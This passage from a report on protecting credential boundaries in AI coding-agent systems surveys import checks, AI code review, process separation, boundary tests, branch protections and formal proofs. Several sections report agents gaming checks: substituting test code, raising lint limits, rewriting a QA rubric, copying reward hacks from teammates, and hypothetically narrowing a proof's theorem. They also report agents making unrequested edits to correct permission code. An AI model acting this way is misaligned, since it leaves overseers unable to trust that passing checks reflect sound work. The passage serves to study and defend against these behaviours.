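Wynter suggests telling agents to look for related problems beyond the findings, but this may lead them to change code that is already correct. When agents working alone reviewed the five correct pull requests, they made unnecessary edits in 61 of 75 runs, and Fable deleted the feature in another five. When CodeAssure reported nothing, the agents left the code alone every time, although their instructions were also narrower. Unnecessary edits to a permission gate are risky because any of them might create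 a way around it. A team could ask the agent to fix the findings but only describe any other problems it sees, so that a person decides whether to change more.

### Changing the test or the rule

An agent can also pass a check by changing the check itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) records a few runs in which agents put substitute code into the test set-up, so the tests passed without showing anything about the original program. Such tampering may be uncommon. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, screened 504 steps by coding agents and found no tests newly marked to be skipped and no passes that the original tests contradicted.

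The rules themselves are easier to change, sometimes with permission. The dashboard's developer let the agent raise limits slightly, such as the maximum function length, if it thought restructuring was unnecessary. The agent often raised the complexity limit, but suggested good improvements when the developer pressed it. Complexity was the one category where the developer had forgotten to explain that raising the limit should be rare.

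In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Agent (Composer/Auto) "Reward Hacked" its own QA rubric to pass evaluation*, a user complained that a coding agent had passed its evaluation by rewriting the quality criteria. A reply points out that the agent had ordinary permission to edit the file, so it didn't bypass any protection, and that the reviewing agents trusted the edited copy. The reply advises reviewers to load the criteria from a fixed earlier version and to block writes to the original.

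Wynter kept the projects' rule files read-only for the same reason. In the example service, making Import Linter's settings read-only prevents an agent from adding an exception, so it has to repair the code or report that it can't. The tests and the list of accepted violations should also be read-only, and human ownership of all these files can add further protection.

Tests that an agent writes for its own code are weak evidence even when the agent is honest. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended programs in stages, and only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that models tend to repeat the faults of existing code when they write tests for it, so the tests pass and the faults stay hidden. An agent that has just moved a credential read into `planner` may well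 write a test that passes only if the read is there.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn reward hacking from each other, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

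When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The rejected code still showed a way to pass the test, which no honest solution did.

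Some agents cheated with no example to copy. Vaid told some single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that had an empty team record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. This may be the most relevant result for conformance checks, because "your change will go in once the checks pass" is an ordinary thing to tell a coding agent.

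The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new session seems to remove most of the effect. In a real project, though, the next agent could still read the accepted code in the repository.

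A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record already marked it as accepted.

The models responded very differently. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than GPT-5.5. That paper also reports that agents built on small open models could lead stronger models to cheat.

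These rates are probably higher than they would be with an ordinary conformance check. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents had no honest way to pass, whereas a forbidden import can usually be fixed properly. But a repository resembles the shared record if a team has merged an exception to its credential rule, because later agents can see both how it was done and that someone accepted it. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents copy such exceptions.

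### AI review of AI code

A second model could look for problems that rules miss, such as a deleted refusal. AI review of agents' code is already fairly common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found at least one AI review on 248,641 of 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents, or about 9%. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in roughly 84% of the reviewed pull requests.

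A second reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a standard formula. If two reviewers miss a share *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

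Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both miss 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between open models of the same family when the models judged factual claims and a simple classifier read each judgement from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. In the example where each reviewer misses 10% of violations, the same drop in correlation would reduce the violations that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 2.0%. Better reviewers can therefore help more than different ones, although the correlations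 were measured on factual claims and not on code.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework, at three levels of reasoning effort. Fifty-five of the patches were wrong but had passed the benchmark's original tests. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of these wrong patches, depending on the model and the level of effort.

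Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort often accepted the same wrong patches. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus accepted 26, Haiku accepted 28, and both accepted 21. Independent mistakes would have produced an overlap of about 13, so the correlation is roughly 0.57. Some of the overlap may come from disputable labels, because for 32 of the patches the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Two of the paper's three authors work for a firm that makes a code review tool.

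In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewing model described the defect in its comments. For a safety boundary, it would help to tell the reviewer which defects must block a change, and to have someone read its comments even when it approves.

Reviewers from different companies may miss fewer of the same errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 43% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%, and both models missed the remaining 65 errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The material was in Korean, and Song didn't check by hand whether the automatic scoring matched findings to errors correctly.

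A reviewer that can rewrite code may make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review solutions to 116 programming problems and submit a final version of each without running the code. The pass rate rose from 72% to 90% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, but fell from 91% to 83% when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's. It did not change when Claude reviewed its own solutions. A reviewer of safety code should therefore probably report problems without editing the code.

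A reviewing model's knowledge of the project may matter more than which company made the model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself, so it tends to miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. Wynter's results are consistent with this. GitHub's Copilot reviewed the same pull requests in its default configuration, and Claude Code then acted on its comments. Copilot could read the maintainers' guides but had no custom review rules. The repair rates were 32% for Haiku and 46% for Sonnet, not clearly better than when each worked alone. This is another reason to write down the purpose of a safety boundary as well as its rules.

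*The End of Code Review* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that agents should now replace human reviewers because they are cheaper, faster and good enough. It presents no new experiment. The cost argument may well hold for routine code, where someone can fix a missed defect later. It is weaker for a credential boundary, where one missed change can expose a token. None of these experiments had people review the same changes, so they can't show whether human reviewers would have missed fewer.

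## What can hold a boundary besides checks on the source code?

Import checks and code reviewers protect a boundary only if they catch a bad change before it is merged. A team can also design the system so that a bad change doesn't work, test the running system for leaks, restrict who may edit critical files, or prove that a leak is impossible under stated assumptions. Each approach covers some of what the others miss, and each can become less effective over time.

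### Separate processes

In the example service, all four modules run as one program, and nothing in Python stops `planner` from calling `broker`'s functions. But operating systems keep separate processes (running programs) out of each other's memory and can refuse a process access to a file.

OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, is the classic example of using this to contain mistakes. Its server needs special privileges throughout a session, for instance to sign messages with the machine's private key. In early versions, the code that handled each connection had full control of the machine, so one programming error could give an attacker that control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the work between a privileged process, the monitor, which holds the key, and a child process with almost no privileges, which handles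 the network traffic.

1. The monitor starts the child under a separate user account and confines it to an empty folder.
2. The child may ask once for the numbers it needs to set up encryption, and once for a signature. It gets the signature but never the key.
3. After that, the monitor accepts only a request to look up a user name.
4. If the name is valid, the monitor accepts attempts to log in, for example with a password.
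5. If the child makes any request that is not on the list for the current stage, the monitor shuts down.

The split changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Afterwards, two-thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues examined five known security flaws and concluded that the split would have contained all of them. One was in a compression library, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

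The designers of the example service could do the same by giving `broker` its own process and user account, and keeping the token in a file that only this account can read. The developer who imports `read_token` into `planner` then gets an error as soon as the code runs, because the operating system won't open the file. It also blocks a saboteur who tries to read the file from `planner`. If `broker`'s code is in another repository and isn't installed alongside `planner`, even the import fails. The forbidden import was the easiest way to build the feature in the original design, but now it breaks the feature, so ordinary tests reveal it.

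The table shows what would happen to each of the five changes that broke credential isolation in the original design.

| Change | Result with `broker` as a separate process |
|---|---|
| `planner` imports `read_token` | Fails when `planner` calls the function |
| `common` re-exports the credential reader | Fails when any module outside `broker` calls the function |
| A new tool starts shell commands | Exposes no GitHub token, because `planner`'s environment no longer contains one |
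| `broker` logs failed requests with their headers | Still leaks if `broker` can write to a folder that the agent can read |
| A settings file loads part of `broker` by name | Fails if the component tries to read the token file, but still leaks if `broker` sends it account records that include tokens |

The remaining leaks pass through `broker` itself. Provos and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the child will attack the monitor through the requests it accepts, so those requests need a careful audit, and another each time someone adds to them. When `planner` needs a token's expiry date, a safe design adds a request that returns only the date. A request that returns the whole account record would be quicker to write, but it would end the isolation, and the operating system would not block it.

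Configuration becomes the other weak point. Someone trying to clear a "permission denied" error could run both processes under one account or make the token file readable to everyone, without touching any source code. An earlier version of OpenSSH's notes describes privilege separation as a setting that is on by default, and a later version calls it mandatory, which leaves one fewer setting to get wrong.

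Putting `broker` in a separate repository adds some protection, because an agent with access only to `planner`'s repository can't alter both sides of the boundary. But each new kind of request then requires coordinated changes in both repositories, and the two programs must stay compatible when one is newer than the other.

### Short-lived credentials

Short-lived credentials with few permissions reduce the harm from a leak but do not prevent the leak. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the agent's virtual machine holds a short-lived credential that works only for that session. Remote Control, which lets a user direct Claude Code on their own computer from a browser, uses several credentials, each with its own purpose and expiry.

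If a token expires after an hour, a copy in last week's log is useless, but an agent that reads the log before the token expires can still use it. Anthropic's engineers didn't consider limited tokens sufficient for Managed Agents. The limits are also easy to loosen. When long tasks fail because a token expires partway through, the obvious fix is to extend its lifetime, and when a service refuses a request, the obvious fix is to issue a token with more permissions.

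### Tests that try to break the boundary

Logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A tool can recognise a crash in any program, but a `planner` that can read a forbidden token still runs normally. A boundary test therefore has to define what counts as a failure. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. Asking a model to attack a boundary may therefore be worth trying before building anything more elaborate.

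A test can attempt a forbidden action and pass only if the system refuses it. For the example service, tests running with `planner`'s permissions could try to open the token file, request a token from `broker`, change a rule in `policy` and delete an entry from `audit`. The deletion test covers the append-only rule, which an import check can't.

However, a forbidden attempt can fail for reasons other than the check. If the test machine has no network connection, a request through `broker` to an unapproved website will fail even if someone has deleted the check. Each test of a forbidden action must therefore also try a permitted one. In this case, a request to an approved website must succeed, and the request to the unapproved one must fail with `broker`'s own error message.

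Dummy credentials work in the opposite way, since the alarm goes off when a fake token appears where it shouldn't. Developers can search for one after a test run, but they can also leave one in the live service. They store it in `broker` next to the real tokens and scan sandboxes, logs and the agent's transcripts for it. This can find a leak that began with a settings change after release, which a test at merge time would miss. Real tokens may have leaked by the same route by then, so the team has to cancel those too.

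As in a test run, the fake token reaches the log of failed requests only if a request that uses it fails, so the service needs to regularly make requests that use the token and fail. The scan also has to cover every place the agent can read.

These tests take little work to write, but they become less useful when the test environment stops matching the live one or when someone adds a log that the scan doesn't cover. A maintainer might also delete the dummy because it looks like an unused account. A coding agent told to make all tests pass could weaken a test that checks for a refusal, so there is reason to restrict who can edit the tests.

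### Who may change what

On GitHub and similar services, a team can block direct changes to its main branch (the version of the code that everyone shares) and require specific people to approve changes to certain folders. In the example service, the protected files would include `broker`, `policy`, the import rules with their exceptions, the boundary tests and the deployment settings. A coding agent could still propose changes to these files, but a person using a different account would have to approve them. An agent that added a forbidden import to `planner` therefore couldn't also approve the exception allowing it.

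This would bring the logging change to a reviewer's attention because that change edits `broker`, while separating the processes might not stop it. The same measure wouldn't flag the new shell tool, because adding it edits only `planner`, but separating the processes protects the token from that change.

Whether a branch rule blocks an agent depends on whose access the agent uses. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub applies the repository's rules to the access the user connected, and Anthropic warns that a rule doesn't block the agent if that access can bypass it. If an administrator who is exempt from the rules connects their account, the agent is exempt too. Some settings are also outside the repository. A project can list its outside tool servers in `.mcp.json`, but Anthropic notes that reviewing this file doesn't show every server a session can load.

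Anthropic's documentation also advises users to verify proposed changes to critical files. This guidance is for customers and doesn't describe who inside Anthropic must approve a change to Claude Code's own permission gate. Outsiders would need to know that to judge how well human review protects the gate.

Human review is also limited by reviewers' time. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. The company's documentation describes "prompt fatigue" as a problem, and users can approve common commands in advance. The backlog of unfixed security flaws is an indirect sign of the strain on maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws that its models found in open-source projects, and it knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Some reports were probably recent, maintainers may have fixed other flaws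 without telling Anthropic, and fixing a flaw takes more work than reviewing a change. The figures suggest that people struggle to keep up with the volume of AI findings, but they don't show whether reviewers miss more violations when they have more to read.

Protecting only a few files gives reviewers more time for each change to those files. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a month for 100 changes, or six minutes each. If agents double the output, that falls to three minutes. But if only ten of the 200 changes touch protected files, and automated review handles the rest, the reviewer can spend an hour on each of the ten. Splitting a program into separate processes helps keep the protected part small. About a quarter of OpenSSH's code, excluding outside libraries, still needed special privileges after such a split.

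The list of protected files can go out of date. If a refactoring moves a credential function from `broker` to `common`, the required reviewer sees the move but won't see later edits to the function unless someone adds `common` to the list. But if the list grows to cover half the codebase, reviewers may start approving changes out of habit.

### What a proof of isolation guarantees

A formal proof covers every run that a mathematical model of the system allows, not only the runs that someone tested. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C code, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code.

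The proof of functional correctness shows that the code does exactly what its specification describes. A further proof covers confidentiality, meaning that one isolated part of the system, called a partition, can't learn another's secrets. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, define this by comparing two states of the system, *s* and *t*. The states match in everything that partition *P* may learn about but can differ anywhere else. The kernel then takes one step from each state, and *P* must not be able to tell the results apart:

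if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈<sub>*P*</sub> step(*t*)

Here *s* ≈ *t* means that the states agree on everything visible to *P* and, if the rules allow the running partition to send information to *P*, on everything visible to that partition too. The condition is a precise version of swapping the GitHub token for another and checking that nothing the agent can read changes. The proof covers all possible states, whereas a test would try only a few tokens. In the original kernel, the choice of what to run next could depend on what other partitions were doing. This violated the condition, so Klein and colleagues changed the scheduler.

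The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. For instance, isolated components must not have write access to each other, according to seL4's documentation. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the proof does not cover timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long something takes. In a talk titled *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick stresses that a system built on a verified version of seL4 is not necessarily isolated, because its designers must also configure it correctly. If `broker` and `planner` ran on seL4, the kernel could stop `planner` from reading `broker`'s memory, but it would still deliver a permitted reply that contained the token.

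The seL4 project reports that, under those conditions, the verified code has had no functional correctness defects since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code.

### Keeping the proof up to date

When the code changes, someone has to recheck the proof and often repair it. The functional correctness proof took 20 person-years. The confidentiality work took Klein and colleagues another 40.7 person-months. They spent only about half of that on the new proof, and the rest on changing the scheduler, reworking the specification and repairing the earlier proofs.

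A new feature can go years without a proof. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, completed the first functional correctness proof for seL4's largest new feature, which supports systems that mix critical and less critical tasks. Until then, anyone who needed the feature had to run an unverified configuration.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude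 wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. This rules out many of the errors that attackers use to break into a process. But the proofs don't establish isolation, because a program could print its token and still exit normally.

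Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models particularly well, because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. A model's mistakes in the proof therefore cause delays but don't make the code less safe. An agent could in principle repair the proof as part of every change to `broker`, which was practical for few teams when the work took experts years. Verifying `broker` and `policy` is also more realistic than verifying a whole harness.

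### When the proof passes but the specification is weaker

A proof checker can't verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Trustworthy Systems warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

Suppose a team has proved that nothing the agent can read ever depends on the token. A maintainer then adds the line to `broker` that logs failed requests, and the proof fails. An agent told to repair the proof could remove the line. It could also narrow the theorem to runs with debug logging off. The proof would then pass, but the token would still leak whenever someone turned debug logging on. Narrowing the theorem is like adding an exception to an import rule, but harder to spot because few reviewers read formal logic.

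Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a benchmark example in which a model translated a deliberately false claim into formal logic. The claim was that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim becomes provable. They also cite an agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they draw these figures from other researchers' studies. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

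One defence is to protect the specification the same way as the import rules. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, describes a template that keeps theorem statements in their own folder and uses separate tools to check that the proofs match them. A related registry lets human experts approve the statements. A person then has to read only the theorem and its definitions, not the proof, though that could still be a lot of reading. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by about a thousand, far more than software in general. He argues that the usual ways of vetting such work can't keep up.

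### Does stronger separation slow work and invite exceptions?

People have a reason to weaken a boundary that makes their work harder. For years, seL4's confidentiality proof required a fixed timetable, built into the kernel, for how long each partition could run. Proofcraft says this made the protection hard to use in practice. In Claude Code's permission gate, a limit that kept slow checks from freezing the interface also left some prohibitions unenforced.

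Separation doesn't have to make the software slower, though. In tests by Provos and colleagues, an uncompressed 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds with privilege separation and 1.989 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Managed Agents responded faster after its parts were separated. Provos and colleagues also found that separation made OpenSSH's code better organised and easier to audit, because it forced them to tidy the interfaces between its parts.

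These results measure machines and code quality but not developers' time. A feature that needs a new type of request to `broker` also needs a message format, changes on both sides and approval from `broker`'s owner. Coding agents can do most of the programming, which weakens the objection that this work takes developers' time, but they can't shorten the wait for a human reviewer. If approval takes two days, a developer with an urgent bug may well ask for a broader token instead.

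A better design can remove the need for an exception. Proofcraft dealt with the timetable problem by letting a system switch between several fixed timetables, such as one for starting up and one for normal operation. It then proved that version too. The owners of `broker` could check its log of refused requests for unmet needs, such as the expiry date.
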